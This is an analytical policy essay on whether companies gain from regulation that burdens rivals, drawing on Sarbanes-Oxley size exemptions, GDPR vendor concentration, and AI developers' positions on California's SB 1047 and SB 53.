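The act seems to have suited large companies better than small ones from the start. Dharmapala (2016), in *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Securities Regulation*, cites a study by Chhaochharia and Grinstein in which large companies' share prices rose in response to the act and small companies' fell. Share prices are imperfect evidence because other news was also moving the market. But the pattern makes sense if more trustworthy accounts benefit every company while the expense mainly burdens small ones.

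Cost figures also show that larger companies spend more on audits and compliance in total, but far less relative to their revenue. In 2006 Fox News reported GAO's finding that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while those worth more than $1 billion paid 13 cents. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) cites a survey in which companies with revenue between $1 billion and $10 billion spent $1 million to $1.3 million a year on internal compliance work, and those with revenue above $10 billion spent around $1.8 million.

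GAO also found that when companies in a sample of 98 lost their exemption, their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, that year. Fees had already risen by $80,000 the year before, perhaps because some companies ask for a trial run, and they rose by another $47,000 the year after. The sample was too small to represent all public companies, and some expect a much larger increase. A biotechnology company told GAO that losing the exemption would double its audit fees to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs.

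Companies near the threshold have tried to stay under it. Dharmapala collected about 161,000 yearly reports of public float from 1993 to 2015 and counted how many fell just below $75 million. To estimate how many would have been there without the rule, Dharmapala fitted a smooth curve to the counts further from the threshold. Before the act, the count just below $75 million matched the curve. From 2003 on, there were 257 more reports between $66 million and $75 million than the 1,334 the curve predicted (about 19 percent more). Some companies stayed well below the threshold, at around $70 million, presumably in case their share price rose unexpectedly on the day their float was measured. Dharmapala infers that the audit duty cost companies near the threshold between $4 million and $6 million each, net of any benefit, over the years they could expect to avoid it.

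*Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2022) found the same crowding below three size limits, including this one. It estimates that the disclosure and governance rules that apply above those limits cost the median public company 4.1 percent of its market value, and small firms proportionally more because much of the cost is fixed.

Researchers disagree about whether staying small did companies any real damage. Ewens and colleagues conclude that firms mainly replaced shares with debt and did not change their operations. Dharmapala found that companies that repeatedly reported a float just below the limit also invested less. An earlier study by Gao, Wu and Zimmermann found that exempt companies cut investment, paid out more cash to shareholders and released bad news in the quarter when their float was measured. Lowering its own share price is expensive for a company, so those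 that did it to avoid an auditor must have disliked the rule a good deal.

Even so, the act had little effect on the number of public companies. Business groups have often blamed it for the decline in stock market listings since 2000. Ewens and colleagues calculate that without the act, the chance of a venture-backed company going public in a given year would have risen only from 0.95 to 0.96 percent, largely because many candidates were small enough to be exempt. Removing all the regulatory costs they measured would have reversed 7.4 percent of the decline. Successful companies do eventually outgrow the exemption, however. "You're going to cross that threshold eventually," Ewens told Columbia Business School.

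The audits have had a modest benefit. GAO cites a study of companies that later had to correct their accounts. Auditors had warned about internal controls in 34 percent of those cases. In the other 66 percent, they had approved the controls and changed their opinion only after the problem became public.

Political pressure has since extended the exemption to larger companies. In May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, proposed new definitions that would put 80.8 percent of public companies in its most lightly regulated category, up from 64.6 percent, Mondaq reported. The remaining fifth account for 93.5 percent of the total public float, according to Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*. Georgiev (2026), a law professor, objected that Congress had meant the relief for new companies to be temporary and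 that the proposal would make it the permanent default. If large companies hoped the audit duty would hold back smaller ones, exempting more companies would weaken that effect.

### A privacy law that helped Google and Facebook

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It limits how organizations may collect and share personal data, gives people rights over their data, and allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's global revenue. It applies to both small and large companies, including foreign ones that serve people in the European Union.

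In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied how the EU's GDPR affected the companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics, video hosting and similar services. Most websites use many such vendors, and a visitor's browser contacts each of them when a page loads, so an outsider can record which vendors a site uses. The researchers took the 2,000 most visited sites in every EU country, the United States, Canada and the world as a whole, for a total of more than 27,000 sites after removing duplicates. They visited each site up to 14 times between May and December 2018, through a connection that made them appear to be in France.

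Within a week of the deadline, the average site had cut its vendors from 14.5 to 12.4, or about 15 percent. Websites mostly dropped small vendors. The concentration index, on which a monopoly scores 10,000, rose from 146 to 171. Among sites that had used both Google's advertising service and a competitor's and then dropped one of the two, 98.9 percent kept Google. Among sites that made the same choice between Facebook and another social media service, 87.2 percent kept Facebook. Concentration fell by about 6 percent when Google and Facebook were left out of the calculation.

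The increase didn't last, except in advertising:

| Type of vendor | Vendors per site after 1 week | Concentration after 1 week | Concentration after 27 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | −15% | +17% | +1% |
| Advertising | −24% | +25% | +6% |
| Hosting | −10% | +2% | −2% |
| Visitor statistics | −11% | +6% | No change |
| Social media | −12% | +4% | −4% |

Johnson and colleagues trust their first-week figures much more than the later ones. They had no unaffected websites for comparison, because even American sites changed how they treated European visitors. Vendor use had also been growing by about 6 percent a year, so its return to the old level by December doesn't mean the law had stopped having an effect. Regulators may have contributed to the rebound by issuing no fines to this industry until the end of 2020.

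The study suggests that Google succeeded because websites chose it, rather than because visitors were more willing to give consent to a famous company. Concentration rose by similar amounts on sites with and without consent tools. Websites may have regarded a large vendor as the better product, or as legally safer, since they answer for what their vendors do with visitors' data.

Other researchers found larger and more lasting harm among mobile apps. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that GDPR led about a third of available apps to exit and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. Using a model of users' demand for apps and developers' decisions to build them, they estimated that the law would reduce total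 app use by about a third in the long run. The loss of new apps matters more for competition than the short-lived shift among website vendors, because users cannot switch to apps that were never released.

Google and Facebook had not asked for the GDPR. French regulators later enforced privacy rules against both companies, fining Google €100 million in 2020 and, in January 2022, fining Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million. Anyone who inferred motive from results, as Stigler recommended, would still have concluded that the two companies were behind the GDPR.

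### Which of these effects AI disclosure could repeat

The clearest similarity is that safety frameworks, like internal controls, have fixed costs, which take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. But this share would be small for a developer at California's $500 million revenue threshold. GAO's median increase of $219,000 would be about 0.04 percent of that developer's revenue. An AI audit could easily cost ten times as much, because auditors have little experience with the work and no settled standards, but that would still be less than half a percent.

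The accounting evidence suggests that size exemptions work, and this lesson also applies to AI disclosure laws. The exemptions spared most of the companies that compliance costs might otherwise have kept off the stock market. The GDPR, which also applied to small firms, was followed by a much sharper fall in market entry. Some companies near the accounting threshold maneuvered to stay exempt, but this would be harder for an AI developer near the revenue threshold. A company can reduce its public float by borrowing instead of selling shares, but to hold down revenue it would have to turn customers away.

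The cost of audits is the hardest to predict. One board member told GAO that the hours auditors spent testing a company's controls had risen from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, and blamed the board that oversees auditors. Officials at the oversight board replied that the standard had not changed since 2007. A requirement that looks cheap when legislators pass it, such as the audit Illinois has added, may become expensive as inspectors ask for more documentation, and its original supporters would have no control over that.

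The tobacco law's strongest effects came from tools that disclosure laws lack. Disclosure laws don't restrict advertising, so a developer with a better model can still tell people about it. They don't require an agency's approval before release, so a newcomer's product can't be left waiting three years for approval while established ones stay on sale. They also can't produce DuPont's kind of gain, which depended on governments removing a cheap product from the market. A law that only makes competitors publish their safety practices doesn't give that help to a developer with a safer but more expensive model.

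The AI disclosure laws have no counterpart to the GDPR's consent rules either, but they might affect business customers in a similar way. Under the GDPR, websites dropped small vendors partly because the websites could be liable for what those vendors did. A business that buys access to an AI model takes on no duties under California's law, whichever developer it chooses. Still, corporate buyers could start asking every supplier for a safety framework. That is one way the law might create the indirect cost to start-ups that venture investors fear. The largest developers would then benefit, whether or not they had planned it.

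## Developers' positions on California's vetoed SB 1047

A year before California adopted its disclosure mandate, its legislature passed a much more demanding bill, SB 1047. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had introduced it in February 2024. Companies had to decide whether they could accept legal responsibility for the safety of their models, so their positions on it are a useful baseline for judging what they later said about milder bills.

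### What the bill would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version that reached the governor, would have covered models trained using more than 10^26 operations, with computing power that cost more than $100 million at market prices. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have had the same duties. The bill had no revenue test, so a start-up with hardly any income would have had the same duties as Google if its investors paid for a big enough training run.

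Like the later laws, SB 1047 required incident reports and a safety framework, which it called a "safety and security protocol". But it also required developers to take reasonable care that their models did not pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The bill defined this as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from serious crimes that a model committed with little human oversight; or other harms of similar severity. Developers could not release a model if an unreasonable risk remained, a ban that California's later law does not include.

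Before training began, the developer would also have had to be able to carry out a full shutdown, which meant stopping the training and switching off every copy of the model under its control. From 2026, it would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the report. The compliance audit would have been broad, covering whether the developer had taken reasonable care as well as whether it had kept its own promises.

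SB 1047 would have let the attorney general sue developers for violations. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the model's computing power, or 30 percent for a later violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. The attorney general could also have sought damages or, before any harm occurred, an injunction (a court order to stop or change what the developer was doing).

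### Who opposed it and who supported it

In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, OpenAI (2024) said it supported the aim of safe development but opposed the bill. It mainly argued that only the federal government should regulate frontier models, since weapons risks are a matter of national security and federal agencies have the expertise. It also warned that engineers and companies might leave California. It said little about whether audits or a duty of care would make models safer. OpenAI suggested that states focus on matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring, but it later endorsed state frontier laws.

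Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024). In a June letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", because nobody had agreed on benchmarks for the safety tests the bill called for. Meta also said the bill placed unrealistic obligations on developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download and alter. It argued that developers would stop releasing such models and that the market could shrink to a handful of products, according to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024).

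Meta's objection about open models had merit. The bill would have kept a developer responsible for taking care over many copies that other people had modified, and a company that gives away its weights can't monitor or recall those copies. The shutdown duty would have applied only to copies the developer controlled, but the duty of care over modified copies was the provision most likely to cost one large developer more than another.

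Elon Musk gave the bill cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post based on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, says his company xAI also supported it. The post also says xAI was advised on safety by Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's three sponsors.

Many opponents called the bill an attempt at regulatory capture by the big AI companies. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* replies that three of the biggest, OpenAI, Meta and Google, opposed it. Their opposition is good evidence that the large developers as a group did not want the bill, but one of them could still have hoped to gain at the others' expense.

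Opponents of the bill made different complaints about its effect on competition. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote that it would create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles for a competitive industry", and more than 130 start-up founders signed a letter against it. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047*, which addressed an earlier version, objected that the cost threshold would penalize companies for investing early. Computing gets cheaper, so if a training run cost $120 million one year and $90 million the next, the first company to do it would be regulated and the company that copied it would not. Such a threshold would favor followers over leaders, so it would be a poor way for a leading company to protect its position.

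### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July that it did not support the bill as it stood, but would if legislators made all the changes it proposed. It wanted to keep what it called the "safety core". Developers would publish a framework of their own design and be honest about whether they followed it. The state would not enforce the framework's contents, but a developer would share liability for a catastrophe if its poor framework had contributed to it.

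Wiener told TechCrunch that he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments", as Zeff (2024), in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, reported. Comparing the July letter with the final text gives a mixed picture:

| What Anthropic asked for | Did the final bill include it? |
|---|---|
| Before any harm, enforce only against missing or ignored frameworks, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Partly. Penalties on developers for safety violations required harm or an imminent threat, but the attorney general could seek an injunction for any violation |
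| Make the quality of a developer's framework a factor in deciding whether it took reasonable care | Yes |
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division, a new state regulator | Partly. The division went, but the Government Operations Agency took over some of its powers |
| Delete rules on the pricing of computing power and AI models | Yes |
| Delete identity checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing power | No |
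| Narrow the whistleblower protections and leave out contractors | No |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident | No, though SB 53 later did |
| Ask for less exact and reproducible descriptions of tests | Partly. Developers still had to record enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, but only "as and when reasonably possible" |
| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | No |

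On 21 August, the same day as OpenAI's letter, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own version. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain of this. He did not ask Newsom to sign it. He worried that auditors might focus on the wrong things and that the attorney general could overreach with injunctions, but thought the burdens would be manageable if officials were sensible.

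Anthropic stopped short of endorsing the bill, but it told the governor that the bill was probably worth having, even though legislators had turned down several of its requests. The bill would have required audits, created a legal duty of care and exposed developers to lawsuits, so this position carried more risk for Anthropic than endorsing existing practice would have.

### Was Anthropic trying to burden its rivals?

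Anthropic's amendments are hard to explain if it wanted to raise its rivals' costs. Most of them would have eased the burden on OpenAI, Google and Meta as much as on Anthropic. Dropping the customer checks would have helped Google in particular, since it also rents out computing power. Anthropic also proposed letting the state raise the threshold for covered models to narrow the law's scope over time, whereas a company that wanted to keep newcomers out would have asked for power to lower it.

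A cynic could answer that Anthropic tried to remove the duties that were new to it and keep the one it had already met, which was to publish a safety framework. Anthropic had published its own in 2023, and it told Newsom that some companies still had none and others were vague about theirs. As in the two-firm example, a supporter profits most from a rule when its own costs don't rise, so asking for a weaker bill is compatible with wanting an advantage.

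The liability proposal could have helped Anthropic too. Under the final bill, a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could consider whether its framework was better or worse than those of comparable developers. A company confident that it had the best framework would have less to fear from a lawsuit than its competitors. Expected damages probably also grow with a model's use, so liability is less of a fixed cost than writing reports and could affect prices and sales. Anthropic, which kept its own models' weights private, did not ask for relief for open models like Meta's.

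But the companies' positions don't match who stood to gain. Anthropic's July letter names OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the developers that already had frameworks, yet both companies opposed the bill, so having a framework was not enough to make a company support it. Meta and xAI, which the letter does not name, would probably have had more new work to do to comply, and they disagreed with each other about the bill. Anthropic may have seen some advantage in the bill, but nothing in its letters suggests that it tried to make the bill more expensive for anyone.

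### Why it objected to enforcement before harm

The public-interest explanation also has a weakness, because Anthropic wanted to restrict the state's power to act before a catastrophe even though it told Newsom that AI might enable serious misuse within one to three years.

Anthropic argued that nobody knew enough to write the safety rules. Its senior staff, including Amodei, had spent months on the company's own safety framework, and applying it to a first product launch still uncovered many ambiguities. Anthropic warned that officials with no experience of building frontier models might require precautions that didn't work and lock the industry into them. It argued that liability would instead leave developers free to experiment, while giving them a strong reason to find precautions that worked. Amodei repeated the argument to KQED in September 2025, recalling "mixed feelings" about the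 bill and a concern that "all these precise tests would be too rigid" and soon out of date.

SB 1047 let each developer choose its own tests instead of prescribing particular ones, though the state could challenge those tests as inadequate. The risk of rigid rules came mainly from guidance that a state regulator might issue later, and from auditors and courts deciding what counted as reasonable.

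The LessWrong post *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments* went through the July letter point by point. It expressed uncertainty about whether the bill was good overall, but argued that Anthropic's main change would remove the chief means of preventing harm, the attorney general's power to sue over a grossly inadequate testing plan, even though some harms are difficult to remedy afterwards. It also expressed doubt that courts, which have no experts in the field, would judge frameworks better than a specialist agency.

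A commenter on the post pointed out that liability stops working when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a precaution would reduce the chance of a $400 billion catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth $4 billion to the public. A developer worth $5 billion can lose no more than that, so the precaution saves it only $50 million in expected damages. If the precaution costs $100 million, the developer has no financial reason to take it. This is a serious problem for Anthropic's proposal, because catastrophes of that size were the reason for the bill. Another commenter suggested that compulsory insurance might help, and Anthropic's August letter mentioned regulating insurance as one possible incentive.

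Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, supported SB 1047 partly because of the whistleblower protections that Anthropic wanted to narrow. He told CalMatters that he had witnessed a safety violation in 2022, when Microsoft released an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without approval. With so much money and power at stake, he didn't think the company "should be trusted to follow their own procedures appropriately". He believed the bill would have prevented the violation or led an employee to report it promptly.

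Anthropic's argument is stronger against detailed rules than against all enforcement before harm occurs. A state can punish a developer for a plainly hopeless safety plan without telling other developers which tests to run. Removing enforcement before harm would also have helped Anthropic commercially, since it would have faced fewer lawsuits. But in August Anthropic accepted that some of this enforcement would remain, which it had little reason to do if it cared only about its own legal exposure.

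In the August letter, Amodei wrote that if a law required only transparency, companies could declare very weak practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval, so "harder incentives" were also needed. He thought that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once best practices were better established. By that timetable, Anthropic should have become more willing to accept such rules from 2026.

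### The veto and the working group

The bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting. But he rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act.

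Supporters did not believe Newsom's explanation for the veto. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi pointed out that Newsom had warned of the bill's chilling effect only weeks earlier, and doubted that he would have signed a bill that covered more companies. The post suggests that the industry had captured the governor. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* similarly blames wealthy technology investors close to him. Lobbying may have decided the veto, but neither post offers direct evidence that it did.

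Newsom then asked a group of experts to help design a better approach. The leaders he chose included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047 and whose start-up was backed by Andreessen Horowitz. The group published a draft in March 2025 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June. It recommended transparency, adverse event reporting and thresholds that officials could adjust as the technology changed, according to the National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025), which describes the approach as "trust but verify".

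Anthropic later praised SB 53, which drew on the report, for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047. The experts had also supported third-party assessments. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) cites that support as the reason for an amendment that would have required yearly compliance audits from 2030. The final law does not include this requirement.

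## Who endorsed and who opposed California's SB 53

After the veto, Wiener introduced a bill that required far less of developers. Anthropic was the only frontier developer to endorse it before it passed. Trade associations argued against it, while OpenAI, Google and Meta neither endorsed it nor openly opposed it. Legislators had removed several provisions that the industry disliked before Anthropic announced its support.

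### How the bill grew and then shrank

SB 53 was largely a whistleblower protection bill when Wiener introduced it in February 2025, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The Senate approved an early version 37 to 0. In July, Wiener added requirements for safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. The newsletter Project Liberty reported that he also wrote to Google, Meta, OpenAI and other companies asking for their input. Wiener's office said the bill codified voluntary commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made, and would create a level playing field.

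On 16 July a committee made the bill stricter. With Wiener's agreement, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a yearly compliance audit, arguing that nobody would let students grade their own exams and expect complete honesty. It delayed the audits until 2030 so that enough auditors could enter the field. Legislators then changed direction, and the text of 5 September was much weaker:

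| Provision | After the July hearing | On 5 September |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Revenue threshold for most duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Updating who must comply | Attorney general, by regulation | Department of Technology advises the legislature |
| Safety framework | "In specific detail" | A description of the developer's approach |
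| Risk assessments of models used inside the company | Published | Confidential summaries sent to the state |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". That change is better evidence of industry influence than anything in Anthropic's endorsement. The governor's experts had supported outside assessment, but trade associations objected to audits, and legislators removed them. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, this looks more like corrosive capture than like a company winning rules to hurt its rivals, although anyone alleging capture would still have to show that removing the audits harmed the public.

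It is less clear which companies pressed for the changes. Politico, in an article that KQED linked to, reported that OpenAI and others had apparently contributed to them. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* says companies mostly complained privately, in Wiener's office, about needless paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws. Anthropic may also have had some influence. In 2024 it asked for contractors to lose whistleblower protection, but the committee's analysis does not say who asked for this in 2025.

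### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after the last amendments. It had not been on the committee's list of supporters in July. The endorsement helped Wiener, but the bill would probably have passed without it. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who had criticized SB 1047, had already told Transformer he was about 75 percent confident that SB 53 would become law by the end of the month.

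Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would formalize what it and many other frontier companies already did, and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as examples. If that was true, complying would cost Anthropic and these three of its largest competitors little. A company hoping to burden those three would then gain little from the law, though it might still hope to burden competitors Anthropic did not name, such as Meta and xAI.

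The claim was slightly too strong. Developers could not already have been reporting incidents to a state office that had no system for receiving reports, and nobody could fine them for breaking a voluntary promise. The committee also noted that the safety documents companies publish with their models varied widely in detail. The law might therefore mean some new work for a company that had published little more than a summary.

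Anthropic also argued that without the law, developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. It gave no example of a company doing so, but KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that the governor's experts had also warned that competition was undermining safety. But Amodei told KQED that Anthropic had done its safety testing while becoming "a profitable and fast-growing company", and that other large developers could do the same. If testing had held Anthropic back so little, its competitors would have less reason to give it up.

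The law does more to ensure disclosure than safety. A large developer can weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, though publicity may discourage some companies from doing this. Amodei had raised the same problem in August 2024, and SB 53 solved only part of it, because the state cannot penalize a developer for writing a weak framework.

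Anthropic also argued that the bill was right to exempt start-ups and smaller companies, which were less likely to build powerful models. Amodei told KQED, "We don't want to stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition." The next month, David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. The exemption is only moderate evidence against the theory that Anthropic wanted to keep newcomers out, because Anthropic did not write it. The privacy committee added a revenue threshold in July to avoid overburdening start-ups, and legislators raised it in September.

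### What Anthropic wanted added

Anthropic said the bill should go further. It worried that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models. It also wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and protections, and regulators to be able to update the rules as the technology changed.

Anthropic's requests for more detail and for power to update the rules, if granted, would have restored some of what legislators had just removed. Anthropic had also changed its position on detail, since in 2024 it wanted less exact descriptions of tests. These requests are some evidence that it did not simply want the weakest law available. But Anthropic said it already documented its own testing, so providing more detail would probably have cost it less than it would have cost a more secretive competitor. Covering more models could also have brought more competitors under the law, although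 the revenue threshold would still have exempted start-ups from most duties.

Anthropic did not call for restoring the audit requirement. Audits would have been a new expense for Anthropic as well as its rivals, so calling for them would have been stronger evidence of its sincerity than calling for a law requiring documents it already produced.

Anthropic also wrote that the federal government was best placed to regulate frontier safety, but that AI would keep advancing before Washington reached agreement. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) treats this preference for federal regulation as a departure from Anthropic's earlier support for state action. The institute, an advocacy group that also supported SB 53, may be overstating the change. A company can prefer one federal law and still want a state law until Congress passes one, and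 earlier in 2025 Anthropic had opposed federal attempts to block state AI laws.

### The trade associations' objections

When the committee met on 11 September, the bill's listed supporters included labor unions, the University of California, many AI safety and children's groups, and only one frontier developer, Anthropic. Five business groups opposed the bill outright, and four more opposed it unless legislators amended it further. The committee warned that some of these groups might not have had time to react to the latest amendments.

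The Consumer Technology Association (2025), which represents more than 1,200 companies, asked Newsom on 12 August to veto SB 53 and four other AI bills. It objected mainly to the bill's audits, which it called unworkable and likely to drive innovation out of California. Legislators removed the audits within weeks, but the association was still listed as an opponent in September. It also thought the definition of catastrophic risk was vague, feared that transparency reports could reveal too much to competitors, and believed that only the federal government should regulate models of such national importance.

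The Chamber of Progress argued in July that developers would have to plan for every conceivable misuse, including speculative ones, and that the paperwork would burden start-ups most. The revenue threshold added later addressed much of the complaint about start-ups. The group also objected to a rule based on the cost of computing power, but the July text, like the final law, used the number of operations, not their dollar cost. Its point about competition was stronger. Publishing test results can help a rival, and this mainly hurts the companies with the most advanced models.

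The California Chamber of Commerce, with TechNet and other associations, made the most detailed case against the bill. In July it compared publishing a company's cybersecurity practices to a bank posting its camera locations and guard routines online. Legislators reduced the required detail, and companies may redact anything that would endanger security. In September the Chamber still considered a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct violations before facing a penalty.

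The Chamber and its allies also objected to exempting small developers. They pointed out that DeepSeek, a relatively small Chinese company, had built a highly capable model, and that the governor's experts had warned against thresholds based on a company's size. This is a reasonable safety argument, but large companies would also benefit if the same rules applied to their smaller competitors. The Chamber of Progress meanwhile criticized the bill for burdening start-ups, so legislators could hardly have satisfied both groups.

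In their July letter, the associations told lawmakers that companies in the industry disagreed, and that the legislature should take this seriously "to avoid granting competitive advantages". The points they listed included how long a company should have to report an incident, how much a transparency report should contain, and whether a developer should be responsible for versions of its model that others have altered. They did not say which companies held which positions, but they evidently thought such details could favor some developers over others, even in a disclosure law.

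### OpenAI's letter and the European code

OpenAI's main public contribution was a letter to Newsom on 11 August from Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer. The letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), did not mention SB 53. Lehane asked California to treat a developer as complying with the state's requirements if it had signed the European Union's Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency.

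AI companies can voluntarily sign the Code of Practice to help show they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. According to Transformer, signatories must write safety frameworks and reports on their models, as in California, but don't have to publish them in full. OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign, and had also agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate its models for national security risks. So under Lehane's proposal, OpenAI would already have done enough to satisfy California.

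Lehane argued that federal agencies could run tests that no state could, because some require national security expertise and sensitive information. He is probably right, but SB 53 required companies to tell the public how they tested their own models, and an agreement with a federal agency would not necessarily require that. He also argued that overlapping sets of rules would slow American companies while Chinese ones ignored them. This argument supports letting companies use one document for several governments more than it supports excusing them from publishing it.

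OpenAI (2025) added in a post the next day that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". Like Anthropic, it wanted smaller developers exempt. Transformer reported that the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage doubted OpenAI cared much about federal leadership, since it had never set out coherent principles for a federal law. He suspected that it really wanted to reduce the number of bills.

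The timing of one change suggests that OpenAI's letter had some influence on the bill. Unlike the July text, the September text let California's emergency services office accept federal laws, regulations or guidance in place of the state's incident-reporting rules, as long as they were at least as strict. Legislators did not accept the other substitutes OpenAI wanted, which were the European code and private agreements with federal agencies.

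### Meta, Google and the venture investors

Meta did not publicly oppose SB 53, according to Politico reporting cited in Becker's Hospital Review's *California enacts 1st US law requiring AI safety disclosures*. This was a change from 2024, when it campaigned against SB 1047, though in August 2025 it set up a political committee to support candidates friendly to AI.

Google appeared on neither of the committee's lists, so its position is harder to determine. The Markup (2025) found that Google had registered to lobby on 17 California bills that year but had taken a public position on only one. Google also pays groups such as the California Chamber of Commerce to influence legislators, so the Chamber's objections to SB 53 might have been Google's too, but The Markup does not report that Google lobbied on this bill.

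Andreessen Horowitz continued to oppose state rules for AI models. Its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, said SB 53 put start-ups at a disadvantage and that states should instead use consumer protection law against harmful uses of AI. That approach suits fraud better than biological weapons, since punishing the user afterwards doesn't undo a mass-casualty attack. The American Innovators Network objected more narrowly in *“Little Tech” Responds to Governor Newsom Signing SB 53 Into Law* (2025). It shared the bill's aim of transparency but feared that 50 states would each write their own rules for models.

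Because of its revenue threshold, SB 53 itself gave few start-ups much to fear. The worry about conflicting state laws was more realistic in September 2025 than it looks now, because New York's legislature had passed a bill with a shorter deadline for incident reports than SB 53's and penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations.

### Do the companies' circumstances explain their positions?

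Each position fits the company's business in some way, but the companies themselves confirmed only some of these connections.

| Who | What might explain the position | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It already published a framework and detailed reports on its models | Documented: Anthropic gave this as a reason |
| OpenAI | It was signing the European code and working with the federal government | Partly documented: Lehane cited both, but not as a way to avoid California's duties |
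| Google | It can leave opposition to the associations it pays | Inferred: the payments are documented, but not for SB 53 |
| Meta | It releases model weights and had not signed the European code | Inferred |
| Venture investors | Their start-ups may one day outgrow the exemption | Inferred: they spoke of harm to start-ups, not of their own returns |

Anthropic's existing practices explain why it could endorse the bill without expecting large compliance costs, but not why it was the only large developer to do so. Anthropic said that OpenAI and Google already had similar frameworks, and Transformer reported that most frontier developers apart from Meta had also signed the European code. If low compliance costs had been enough, at least OpenAI and Google should have endorsed SB 53 too. Conviction could explain the difference, and so could the value to Anthropic of being known as the careful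 company.

Meta may have taken a milder tone because it releases its models' weights, and SB 53 dropped the duty of care over modified copies that Meta had objected to in SB 1047. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition still wanted the law to state that a developer's obligations don't cover models that unrelated companies have substantially modified, which would help any company that releases its weights. Meta also had less to gain than OpenAI from Lehane's proposal because it had not signed the European code, although it could still have entered a federal agreement.

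### Who changed their tone

The committee approved the final text by 12 votes to 1 on 11 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and the Senate gave final approval two days later by 29 votes to 8. Newsom signed it on 29 September. In its announcement, the California Governor's Office presented the law as a way to protect the public while helping the industry grow.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI then said it was "pleased" that California had created a path toward harmonization with the federal government. That path was the part of the law closest to OpenAI's August request. Meta called the law "a positive step". Tech Policy Press noted that neither company had openly endorsed the bill beforehand, and a company gives up little by praising a law that has already passed. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which had opposed the bill, promised to keep working with the governor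 so that new laws would not place undue burdens on innovative companies. The Chamber of Progress and Andreessen Horowitz remained critical.

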